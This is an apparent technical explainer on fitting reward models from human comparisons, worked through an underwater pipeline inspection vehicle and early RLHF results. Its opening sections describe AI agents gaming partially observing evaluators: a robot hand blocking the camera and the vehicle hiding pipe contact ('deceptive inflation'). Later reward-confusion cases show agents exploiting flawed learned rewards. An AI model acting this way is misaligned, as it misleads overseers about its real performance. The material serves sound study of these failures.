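Some clips mislead even a careful labeller. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post about the Christiano team's work, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because people preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, and training made such clips more common. The researchers fixed the problem by adding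 thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of failure in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the behaviour that seems better on that belief. If the fitting program treats the answers as if the person had seen everything, the agent learns to maximise the reward that people believe it has earned. Lang and colleagues prove that, when events fully determine what the person sees, a resulting policy that is worse than the best possible one must do at least one of two things. In "deceptive inflation", it makes people overestimate its performance more than the best policy would. In "overjustification", it gives up some real performance so that people underestimate it less.

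Both can happen to the inspection vehicle. Suppose the inspectors see only the picture from its camera, which can point at the weld or tilt to include the gap between hull and pipe. A good picture of a weld earns up to 10 points, and contact with the pipe subtracts 20. A close pass ends in contact half the time, and a careful pass never does. When the gap is out of view, the inspectors assume a 10% chance of contact, so they subtract 2 points from their estimate. The numbers are illustrative averages.

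| Pass and camera position | Picture | True value | Value the inspectors believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, camera on the weld | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Careful, gap in view | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Close, camera on the weld | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Close, gap in view | 9 | −1 | −1 |

The careful pass with the camera on the weld is the best option, but the inspectors give their highest rating to the close pass with the camera on the weld. The vehicle therefore learns to bump the pipe where they can't see it, which is deceptive inflation. More suspicious inspectors would do less harm. If they assumed that half of all unseen passes end in contact, they would value the two passes with the camera on the weld at −2 and 0, and the careful pass with the gap in view would win at 7. The vehicle would then give up a point of picture quality to prove that it isn't touching the pipe, which is overjustification. In this example,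 suspicion changes the vehicle's choice once the assumed chance of contact exceeds 15%.

Lang and colleagues show that a program can sometimes correct for people's partial view if it has a model of what they infer from it. In other cases, several different reward functions fit the answers equally well, and more answers of the same kind won't show which is right. It is simpler to show people more. The vehicle's simulator registers every contact, so the screen can display a warning light or a second view from outside. The reward model then needs the same information, for instance from a contact sensor. Otherwise it receives opposite verdicts on identical pictures and can only average the verdicts.

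### When labellers disagree

Two inspectors can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. To find out which, the owner can give both inspectors the same 200 pairs and repeat those pairs a week later. If each inspector makes mistakes independently on 7% of answers, they will disagree on about 26 pairs, and each will contradict about 26 of their own earlier answers. If they disagree with each other on 50 pairs but each contradicts only 26 of their own answers, they probably have different standards.

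A single reward model fitted to everyone's answers tends to reflect the preferences of whoever answers most. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that once one group's share of the answers passes a threshold, the model's ranking matches that group's completely. The threshold depends on the case but is never below half. They also trained a reward model for a simulated running robot on answers from a majority who wanted it to run forwards and a minority who wanted it to run backwards, with ten times as much data from the majority. The model over-rewarded running forwards. If one inspector likes slow passes and answers 1,800 of the 2,000 pairs, the other inspector's preference for speed will have little effect on the model.

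Despite this imbalance, a reward model can still learn standards that everyone shares. In the same experiment, everyone wanted the robot to respect a speed limit, and the model scored safe runs above unsafe ones. The accompanying proof assumes that everyone's penalty for an unsafe step is more than 2L times the largest reward or penalty that anyone's personal taste gives to a step, where L is the number of steps. For a ten-second clip of 100 steps, the penalty must be more than 200 times as large. Both inspectors would have to reject a clip with a single bump, however much they liked the rest of it. Lin and Brown also assume unlimited data, so with 2,000 answers the agreement on safety still needs checking.

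Another approach, used in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is to sort people into a few groups and train one policy per group instead of one for everyone. Each person marks single clips as good or bad. The program assigns each person to the reward model that best fits their marks, refits each model mainly on its own group, and repeats. Kim and colleagues tested this on 30 scripted users with 50 or 100 marks each. With three or five groups, both average satisfaction and satisfaction among the least satisfied 30% were higher than with one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. They didn't test real people, whose wishes may not fit neatly into groups.

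Grouping suits a company that sells vehicles to many customers with different preferences, although each extra policy must be tested separately before it controls a dive unsupervised. With two inspectors and one vehicle, it makes more sense to have them discuss the disputed pairs and add a rule to the instructions.

### AI models as labellers

An AI labeller is a model that judges the clips in place of a person, using a written description of the task. Unlike a synthetic labeller, it has no access to the true reward. It is available at any hour and costs far less than a specialist, so it could judge many more pairs than the inspectors have time for.

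The evidence favours mixing human and AI answers over replacing human answers entirely. For language models, *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a program to decide which questions should go to people and which to a model. Reward models fitted to the mixture did better than those fitted to either source alone. In robotics, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process both images and text on recordings of real robots, and none of them judged well across all the tasks. Torne and colleagues add that recent reward models of this kind score progress on the task and ignore how the robot achieved it. Much of what matters for an inspection vehicle is how it does the task, since it can photograph the whole pipe but hit it while doing so.

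An AI labeller's mistakes also tend to repeat, whereas a tired inspector's are more or less random and partly cancel out over 2,000 answers. A model that mistakes a shadow for a crack may do so every time, and the vehicle can learn to produce shadows. Before using the model, the owner should therefore compare its answers with the inspectors' on pairs they have already judged, separately for cracks, silt and near contact. Good agreement on bare pipe would justify using the model only for bare pipe.

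### Signs of bad labels

Some checks need only the stored answers and response times. If a program places the clips on the left and right at random, a labeller should choose the left clip about half the time. A labeller who chooses it fewer than 450 or more than 550 times, out of 1,000 answers that chose a clip, almost certainly favours one side. A labeller can reject a crash at a glance, but a long run of answers in under two seconds for ten-second clips suggests that the labeller isn't watching them.

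The owner should also count the "can't tell" answers separately for each kind of situation. The overall rate could be 3% while the rate in silty water is 40%, which would leave the reward model with little guidance there. The dates of the answers matter too, because a week without judgements is a week of training that nobody has assessed.

Other checks use the simulator's log. The owner can mix in 50 pairs in which one clip shows a clean pass and the other an obvious collision. More than two or three wrong answers would suggest that the inspectors were careless or misread an instruction. The owner can also use the log to find every pair in which only one clip contains contact, whether or not it is visible. If the inspectors choose the clip without contact in only 60% of those pairs, they probably can't see the contact, and the display needs changing before they judge any more clips.

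Reward pits are harder to find in the inspectors' answers, because each answer can look reasonable by itself. They show up in the vehicle's behaviour, for example when it keeps turning towards the same joint without photographing it. The owner can then check which clips of that movement the inspectors preferred, and ask the inspectors to judge longer clips that show whether the turn led to a picture.

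## Fitting the reward model

The inspectors' 2,000 answers contain no numbers, but the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for every decision the vehicle makes, ten times a second. To produce these numbers, a program fits a reward model to the answers, using an assumed rule for how people choose between clips. It adjusts the model until the recorded answers are as probable as possible under that rule.

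### From answers to rewards

The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. The program adds up the reward model's outputs over all the steps of each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the clips get weights of e^R₁ and e^R₂, and the probability that a person prefers the first clip is its share of the combined weight:

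$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e^R₁ gives the second, which is the logistic function of R₁ − R₂, so the probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

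Suppose the vehicle's reward model assigns an average reward of 0.02 per step to one ten-second clip and 0.01 to another. Each clip has 100 steps, so the totals are 2.0 and 1.0 and the weights are 7.39 and 2.72. The predicted probability that an inspector prefers the first clip is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 0.731.

The program measures how well such predictions fit the answers with the cross-entropy loss:

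$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

Here (μ₁, μ₂) is the stored answer, for example (1, 0) if the inspector chose the first clip. In that case the pair adds −ln 0.731 = 0.31 to the loss. If the inspector chose the second clip, the pair adds −ln 0.269 = 1.31. Training changes the network in small steps that lower the loss, and a surprising answer influences these steps more than an expected one.

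Each answer applies to a whole clip, but the reward model has to score individual steps. It can learn which steps mattered because the same network scores every step of every clip. The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the reward is a weighted sum of measured features. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitting is then a logistic regression on the differences in features between the two options being compared.

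Suppose the model assigns a reward of 0.05 to each step with a sharp picture and −0.5 to each step in contact with the pipe. One clip has 60 sharp steps and no contact, and the other has 80 sharp steps and 5 steps of contact. Their totals are 3.0 and 1.5, so the model predicts an 82% chance that the inspector will prefer the first clip. If the inspector does, training lowers the reward for contact, but it also slightly lowers the reward for sharpness, because the preferred clip had fewer sharp steps. Pairs without contact correct the change to sharpness. A feature keeps its weight if it consistently appears in the clips people prefer, whether or not it is the reason they prefer them.

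### Allowing for slips

People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is plainly better. The Bradley-Terry formula makes such slips almost impossible when the difference in totals is large, so a single one can add a great deal to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random:

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.1 \times 0.5$$

In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.731 to 0.708. It makes little difference to the loss there, but a lot when the model predicts a large gap:

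| Difference in totals | Expected answer, no allowance | Surprising answer, no allowance | Expected answer, with allowance | Surprising answer, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 0.06 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 10.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Without the allowance, a mistaken label on a pair whose totals differ by 10 pulls those totals together as strongly as 22,000 correct labels on similar pairs push them apart, which is eleven times as many answers as the inspectors will give. With the allowance, 19 correct labels balance the mistaken one.

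However, the formula can't distinguish a mistaken inspector from a mistaken model. If the reward model wrongly puts a silty clip 10 points ahead of a clear one, the allowance also cuts the effect of the inspector's correct answer to less than a thousandth. This is one reason to stop the model from becoming very confident on little evidence.

The allowance for random answers should match how often the labellers give them. Someone who answers at random 10% of the time gets 5% of obvious pairs wrong, since half of the random answers are right by luck. The vehicle's owner has mixed in 50 pairs with an obvious collision. If the inspectors get two of them (4%) wrong, the allowance should be about 8%, although 50 pairs give only a rough estimate.

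### Preventing the model from memorising

A network that takes in camera images has far more parameters than 2,000 answers can determine, so it could fit every answer by memorising incidental details of the clips. Once it ranks all the training pairs correctly, it can also reduce the loss by doubling its outputs, which makes every prediction more confident without the model learning anything new.

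The program keeps some answers out of training and calculates the loss on them separately to detect memorising. Christiano and colleagues limited memorising with L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the training loss. They adjusted the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the vehicle's reward model has a loss of 0.30 in training and 0.54 on held-out answers, the ratio is 1.8 and the program raises the penalty. At a ratio of 1.03 it lowers the penalty, because the model could probably learn more from the data. In Atari they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that its output can't depend on any single part. Ibarz and colleagues, who also had only a few thousand pairs, added random noise to the input images and a penalty on large outputs.

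The agent's reward is the average output of the three networks in Christiano and colleagues' ensemble. For each network, the program draws as many pairs as there are answers, but it can draw the same pair more than once, so with 2,000 answers each network misses about 736 of them. If one network learns an error from a few odd answers, the others may not share it, and averaging weakens it, but averaging does not correct an error that comes from the whole set of clips.

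The program shifts and rescales each network's outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before averaging them. Otherwise a network whose outputs vary by 2 would dominate the average over one whose outputs vary by 0.2, even if both ranked every clip identically. A fixed spread also helps the agent learn. Ibarz and colleagues found deep reinforcement learning very sensitive to the reward's scale, so they repeated the normalisation every 100,000 steps.

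The program may also have to decide how long to keep old answers. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, to give enough weight to new behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues kept all the answers. Keeping them all is safer for the vehicle, because the staged collisions are in the first batch. A later, more careful policy won't produce new collisions, and a reward model that stops training on them may gradually stop penalising them.

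### What comparisons cannot determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that several reward functions often fit people's answers equally well, even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if all of those functions lead to the same best policy.

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. Adding c per step raises the total of every 100-step clip by 100c, so the differences between clips stay the same, and so do the predicted answers. The constant doesn't affect the best policy either, as long as every run has the same length.

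But the inspection vehicle can end a dive early by surfacing. As an illustration that ignores discounting, suppose inspection earns an average of 0.01 per step, hovering with nothing left to photograph earns 0, and the run ends when the vehicle surfaces. A full dive of 432,000 steps is then worth 4,320, so the vehicle should not surface at the start. Subtracting 0.02 from the reward at every step leaves the model's predictions for every comparison unchanged, but the full dive is now worth −4,320 and the best policy is to surface at once. If 0.02 is added instead, even hovering earns reward, so the vehicle should stay down until its battery is flat.

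*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem with a simulated delivery van whose run ends when it reaches its destination. Reward models fitted to summed reward performed extremely badly until the researchers added a stopgap to deal with the constant. Normalising the outputs to a mean of zero doesn't solve this, because the constant then depends on which clips are in the data. If most of the labelled clips show good passes, a slightly worse than average pass gets a negative reward, and the vehicle can get more reward by abandoning the pass.

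Christiano and colleagues avoided early endings. When a simulated robot fell over, the run continued and the robot received a penalty. They said they did this because an ending gives the agent a hint about the task, but it also makes the constant harmless. The vehicle's owner can do something similar by letting every simulated dive run for 12 hours, with the vehicle floating at the surface for any remaining time. The reward model scores those steps too, so a constant affects floating and inspecting equally. The inspectors then need to judge some clips of the vehicle floating, using a rule for when surfacing was right.

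Comparisons also don't determine the overall scale of the rewards unless we know how consistent the labellers are. Large rewards with inconsistent labellers predict the same answers as small rewards with consistent ones. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy gets the most reward, but it does affect how well the agent learns. If training also includes a penalty that doesn't depend on the reward model, doubling the rewards reduces that penalty's relative weight.

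The relative sizes of rewards matter more, and the program can infer them only from how often people's answers vary. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has equal chances of earning a prize or −10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who compares single outcomes and never makes a mistake ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, so their answers can't show which action is better. Mistakes are informative because people make more of them when two outcomes are close in value.

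The same problem arises if the inspectors reject every clip with a bump. Their answers show that a bump is much worse than a blurred picture, but a penalty of 5 fits them almost as well as a penalty of 50, so the fitted value may depend on the strength of the regularisation. Suppose a close pass has a 10% chance of contact and would earn 2 extra points for a better picture. The expected loss from contact is 0.5 points if the penalty is 5, so the vehicle should take the risk, but 5 points if the penalty is 50, so it shouldn't. The staged choices between a light bump and a missed crack help to narrow this range.

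Finally, the loss depends only on clips that people have judged. Suppose a current has washed away the seabed under part of the pipe, and no clip shows the vehicle passing through the gap. The reward model still outputs a number for this behaviour, but no human judgement constrains it. The three networks may give different numbers, which would be a useful warning, but they may also share the same error.

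### Whether people add up reward

The Bradley-Terry model for clips assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider what else the agent could have done and what state it is in when the clip ends. One of their examples compares two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total because the car hasn't yet touched the wall, but most people would probably prefer the second.

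Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with the lower regret:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t} \left[V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from situation s onward, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it first takes action a. A clip's regret is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, so it is zero if every action is the best available. If actions have predictable results, regret equals V* at the start of the clip, minus the reward collected during it, minus V* at the end. The probability of preferring the first of two clips is the logistic function of the second clip's regret minus the first's.

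People can judge regret only if they know what the best action would have been. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) makes the weaker assumption that people judge a clip by adding the reward in it to an estimate of how the agent will do afterwards if it keeps behaving as it has been. It also assumes that they don't subtract anything for a favourable start.

The vehicle's inspectors might see the following clips. The numbers are illustrative. For simplicity, the vehicle performs the same later in both accounts, and there is no discount.

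| Clip | Value at start | Reward in clip | Value at end | Regret | Reward plus end value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp pictures, about to hit the pipe | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B: blurred pictures, steering clear of the pipe | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| C: good work in silty water | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| D: dawdling beside a weld in clear water | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Inspectors who add up reward prefer clip A to clip B with a probability of 88%. The probability is 5% if they judge by reward plus end value and under 1% if they judge by regret. These two newer accounts give opposite predictions for clips C and D. An inspector who judges by regret prefers C with a probability of 88%, because the vehicle did the best it could in bad conditions. For one who judges by reward plus end value, the probability is 2%, because D leaves the vehicle in a better position.

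The total-reward and regret accounts also differ when luck affects the outcome. A close pass that could easily have ended in a bump, but didn't, has a high total reward, but it also has high regret if it wasn't worth the risk. The owner of a vehicle that will work alone would rather have inspectors penalise the decision than reward the luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or question design can influence which they choose.

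Knox and colleagues studied how people answer by teaching crowd workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, then asking them to compare short clips of a van. After removing people who hadn't understood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The loss per answer on held-out data was 0.69 for coin-flipping, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses are roughly equivalent to giving the actual answers probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret described people better than summed reward did, but neither predicted single answers well.

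With about 180 answers or more, both the regret and summed-reward accounts led to near-optimal driving in every test, but with about 90 or fewer, regret succeeded more often. These results may overstate how well summed reward works, because Knox and colleagues collected some of the pairs solely to help it. But calculating regret requires finding the best policy for every reward function considered during fitting. Knox and colleagues could approximate this for a small grid and a reward that was a weighted sum of known features. It would be much harder for a vehicle that works from camera images.

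Less evidence supports the account by Assmus and colleagues. They tested it on simulated robots and a language model, with programs answering in place of people. In the robot tests these programs followed the proposed rule, so the good results don't show that people follow it. SP3O also trains the policy from comparisons without a reward model. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that it needs many answers throughout training, which rules it out for two busy inspectors.

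In practice, most projects fit the reward model as if labellers compared summed reward, however they really judge. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret instead. The network then learns how far each action falls short of the best one. The best actions score zero and all others score less, so an agent that maximises the total still chooses well if all runs have the same length. But the best action depends on the conditions. Hitting the pipe is bad in any current, whereas the best thruster setting in the simulator may be wrong in a stronger current. A reward model that has learned the best settings is therefore less useful when conditions change.

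If people judge a clip by the reward earned in it plus the value of the state it ends in, fitting their judgements with summed reward alone may create the kind of reward pit that trapped the Atari agents. For example, a clip that ends beside an unphotographed weld looks promising, so the model may assign high reward to being there, and the vehicle may learn to hover beside the weld without ever taking the picture.

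Labellers are told to judge only what happens in the clip so that their choices reflect summed reward, but they don't always follow this instruction. The owner can check by using the simulator's log to find 50 pairs like A and B and seeing which clips the inspectors prefer. If they usually prefer the clip in which the agent steers clear, the simplest remedy is to extend such clips by a few seconds. Clip A then includes the collision, and B is the better clip under all three accounts.

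### Cues that accompany good behaviour

A reward model can predict people's answers accurately and still reward the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a program that knew the true reward labelled 52,326 pairs of complete runs. The researchers then trained one policy on the reward learned from these labels and another on the true reward.

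| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one. The low success rates therefore occurred because the bad policy was doing what the model rewarded, not because the policies were poorly trained.

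In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost every recorded run, so a smaller signed distance in front of the face was correlated with success. The reward model learned to reward a decrease in this distance instead of closeness to the mouth. Past the mouth, the distance becomes negative and keeps decreasing, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the joints tended to move slightly faster in good runs. The reward model gave speed a small positive weight, and the agent folded its arm and spun far faster than in any recorded run. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion.

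Held-out answers don't reveal that a reward model relies on a misleading cue, because they come from the same recordings, where the cue also predicts the answers. Resampling the answers doesn't remove the cue either. Labelling mistakes made the problem worse. When Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of human inconsistency, the reward models' accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance collapsed. One group of reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

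The choice of inputs made a large difference. In the reaching task, performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds. Removing inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the model needed. Missing information was just as damaging. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The reward model may therefore need information that the policy can do without.

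Some qualities are hard to learn from raw measurements. For example, whether a robot scratches an itch successfully depends on contact, movement and force together. Tien and colleagues found that more data and larger networks didn't produce a reward model that could train a robot to scratch, but performance improved greatly when they added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

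A program supplied the labels in all three tasks, and no one judged the agents' new behaviour during training. A person who saw the spoon behind the patient's head would have rejected that behaviour at once. The results therefore apply most directly to a reward model that receives no further labels after the first fit.

The inspection vehicle's reward model could learn a cue similar to the one in the feeding task. In most of the bad early clips, the vehicle drifts up and loses sight of the pipe, so greater depth correlates with better pictures. If the reward model receives the depth gauge reading, it may learn that deeper is always better, and the vehicle would then press itself against the pipe. The owner should leave the depth gauge and compass out of the reward model's inputs, vary the depth of the simulated pipe, and include clips in which the vehicle is too low.

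The reward model also needs a short history, because a single picture doesn't show that a thruster fired a few seconds before the silt rose. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues gave their reward model the last four frames, but the vehicle's reward model needs several seconds. The simulator can also supply the contact signal and a marker for each weld the vehicle has fully photographed. The real vehicle doesn't need either signal to act, because it chooses its actions during a dive using the policy, not the reward model.

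## Training the agent on the learned reward

The fitted reward model can score every step of simulated diving, including the 99% or more that the inspectors will never watch, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can use it like any other reward function. However, the reward model keeps changing during training, because the inspectors continue to judge new clips.

### The loop, step by step

One round of training for the inspection vehicle might cover 100 hours of simulated diving, or 3.6 million decisions, so 20 rounds make up the planned 2,000 hours. The round length is illustrative, but the order of the steps is general:

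1. The current policy controls the vehicle in the simulator, and a program records what the vehicle observes and does.
2. The reward model gives a number to every recorded step.
3. The reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high total become more likely.
4. A program cuts the new recordings into clips and selects pairs of them.
5. The inspectors compare the pairs, and the program adds their answers to the stored ones.
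6. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the old and new answers together.
7. The next round begins with the refitted model. Training ends when the inspectors are satisfied with the behaviour or the labels run out.

Training the agent and updating the reward model can overlap, as they did for Christiano's team, or alternate. Ibarz and colleagues alternated them over 500 rounds of 100,000 agent steps each, keeping the reward model fixed within a round. When a program supplied the labels, they arrived as soon as a round ended. Human labellers answered only about every six hours, by which time the agent had completed another 12 rounds, so the reward model was up to 1.2 million steps behind the agent's behaviour.

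The vehicle could fall much further behind. If the computer simulates 50 hours of diving per hour, the agent goes through 800 simulated hours, or 40% of its training, in 16 hours without an inspector at the screen. Agents can go badly wrong when labels stop, so the owner should pause training after each round until the inspectors have answered. The owner loses little by pausing, because the whole run needs only 40 hours of computing.

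### A reward that changes under the agent

Suppose after three rounds the reward model gives the vehicle 0.03 per step for passing close to the pipe, where the pictures are sharpest. The inspectors then reject several close passes because of silt, and after the next refit the same behaviour earns −0.02. The vehicle has spent 300 hours learning a habit that now loses reward. It can recover only if it still occasionally tries wider passes and its learning algorithm stops relying on the old reward values.

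Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because these methods cope well with a changing reward. Such a method runs the current policy for a while, then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. It then discards the recordings, along with any outdated rewards. For Atari, they used advantage actor-critic, in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect. For the simulated robots, they used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much one update can change the action probabilities.

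The training settings came from ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the entropy bonus, which slightly rewards the agent for varying its choices, was adjusted in the robot tasks. A policy that chooses evenly between two manoeuvres has an entropy of 0.69, while one that picks the same manoeuvre 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06. At the weight of 0.01 used in most of the robot tasks, the varied policy would receive about 0.006 more per step, whereas the rewards themselves had a standard deviation of 1. The bonus is too small to outweigh a clear difference in reward, but it discourages the agent from settling on one manoeuvre when the reward model scores the two almost equally.

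Throwing recordings away is practical in a simulator but not on a physical robot. Torne and colleagues reject policy gradient training for real robots because it needs too much practice. An off-policy method stores its recordings in a replay buffer and learns from each one several times. Outdated rewards also stay in the buffer unless a program rescores the recordings.

Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem by storing no rewards. Their buffer held the last million steps of the agent's own experience plus the expert's demonstrations, and the reward model scored each batch when the agent learned from it. PEBBLE, a method that Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021, instead rescores the whole buffer after every refit. The two approaches can take about the same amount of computation. The Atari agent learned from 32 stored steps after every four new ones, so the reward model ran eight times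 per new step. Rescoring a million steps after every 100,000 new ones would have meant running it ten times per new step.

For the inspection vehicle, a million steps is 28 hours of diving. If 5% of them come from close passes and are not rescored, the policy would keep training on 50,000 steps in which closeness earns 0.03, until newer recordings replaced them in the buffer. Rescoring corrects these rewards at once. The agent's estimates of long-term reward take longer to correct, because a network learned them from the old rewards and must relearn them.

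Neither kind of algorithm scored higher in every game. Without demonstrations, Ibarz's off-policy agents scored 1,600 points in Enduro and 100 in Breakout, where the policy gradient agents of 2017 had scored 0 and 20. The off-policy agents scored lower in Beamrider (3,000 against 10,000) and Q\*bert (5,800 against 13,000). The comparison is rough because the off-policy agents had more labels (6,800 against 5,500), but it shows that an agent can learn from a changing reward model with either kind of algorithm.

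The learned reward is least reliable at the start, when a few answers can change most of what the model has learned, so both Atari teams fitted the model to a first batch of answers before the agent trained on its rewards. Ibarz and colleagues then trained the policy on the expert's demonstrations a second time, using the model's rewards, before the main loop began.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also fits a reward model to comparisons from earlier tasks, then keeps adjusting it during the new task without human judgements of the new behaviour. A program finds labelled pairs from the earlier tasks that resemble each new pair, copies their labels, and gives doubtful matches less weight. Wang and colleagues report that, on benchmarks for robot manipulation and locomotion, the method matched or outperformed methods that used human labels for the new task. The approach depends on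 people wanting similar things in both tasks. If the owner later sends a vehicle to inspect power cables, it could learn from the pipeline labels to avoid silt and collisions, but not to meet a standard that applies only to cables.

### A label budget for the vehicle

Early answers matter most because everything the agent learns afterwards depends on them. But the reward model also needs fresh answers whenever the policy reaches new situations. Christiano and colleagues balanced these needs by letting the rate of labelling fall during training:

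$$\text{rate}(T) \propto \frac{K}{T + K}$$

T is the number of steps so far, and K is the number of steps after which the rate is half its starting value. K was 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues used the Atari version to spread 6,300 labels over 50 million steps. By this formula, about 1,820 of them fall in the first tenth of training and about 250 in the last.

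The vehicle's owner can use the same formula with K at 200 simulated hours. The first fit takes 500 of the 2,000 pairs, and the other 1,500 follow the curve (illustrative numbers, rounded):

| Simulated hours | Pairs | Pairs per 100 hours | Inspectors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | – | 2 h 5 min |
| 0–200 | 430 | 215 | 1 h 48 min |
| 200–600 | 430 | 108 | 1 h 48 min |
| 600–1,400 | 430 | 54 | 1 h 48 min |
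| 1,400–2,000 | 210 | 35 | 53 min |

The owner spreads the three kinds of pair chosen earlier (rare events, information gain and random) evenly over these periods.

The formula depends only on elapsed time, but policies don't change at a steady pace. The vehicle might learn a new way of passing a weld after 1,500 hours, when few judgements are scheduled. The owner could reserve 100 of the last 210 pairs for unexpected behaviour. Some pairs must also come from the final round, or the vehicle will go to sea with a policy that no inspector has judged.

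### The results of 2017 and 2018

Christiano and colleagues first tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pole to making a four-legged robot run, with 700 human comparisons for each task. For reference, they trained other agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, or on the true reward. With 700 labels, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although their progress was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The team suggests that a fitted model also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes a task easier to learn.

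The results from human judgements, each from a single run, have other weaknesses. One of the researchers did the judging for two of the tasks because time was short, and progress in Hopper was irregular because a contractor didn't follow the labelling schedule.

The seven Atari games were harder, and each had 5,500 human comparisons. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model couldn't learn to read it. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with only 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true score. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents trained with synthetic labels approached that performance more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached it, though they improved a good deal and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders.

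The researchers also taught three behaviours that had no score. They used 900 comparisons to teach the backflip, 800 to teach a simulated two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them. The Enduro agent did so for much of the time, but changes in the scenery disrupted this. The researchers judged all the comparisons themselves, and the only way to assess the results is to watch the videos.

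A year later, Ibarz and colleagues tested agents on nine games with a budget of up to 6,800 labels, or about nine hours of work at their assumed labelling rate. They also tried a half, a quarter and a sixth of that budget. Agents that learned from demonstrations and comparisons beat agents that only copied the demonstrations in every game except Private Eye, and in six games they did so at every budget. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

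The next table compares the scores of these agents with those of a similar algorithm that had the true reward. The agents were trained with all 6,800 synthetic labels and the automatic comparisons made from demonstrations. The last column gives the average score of the expert who supplied the demonstrations.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
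| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
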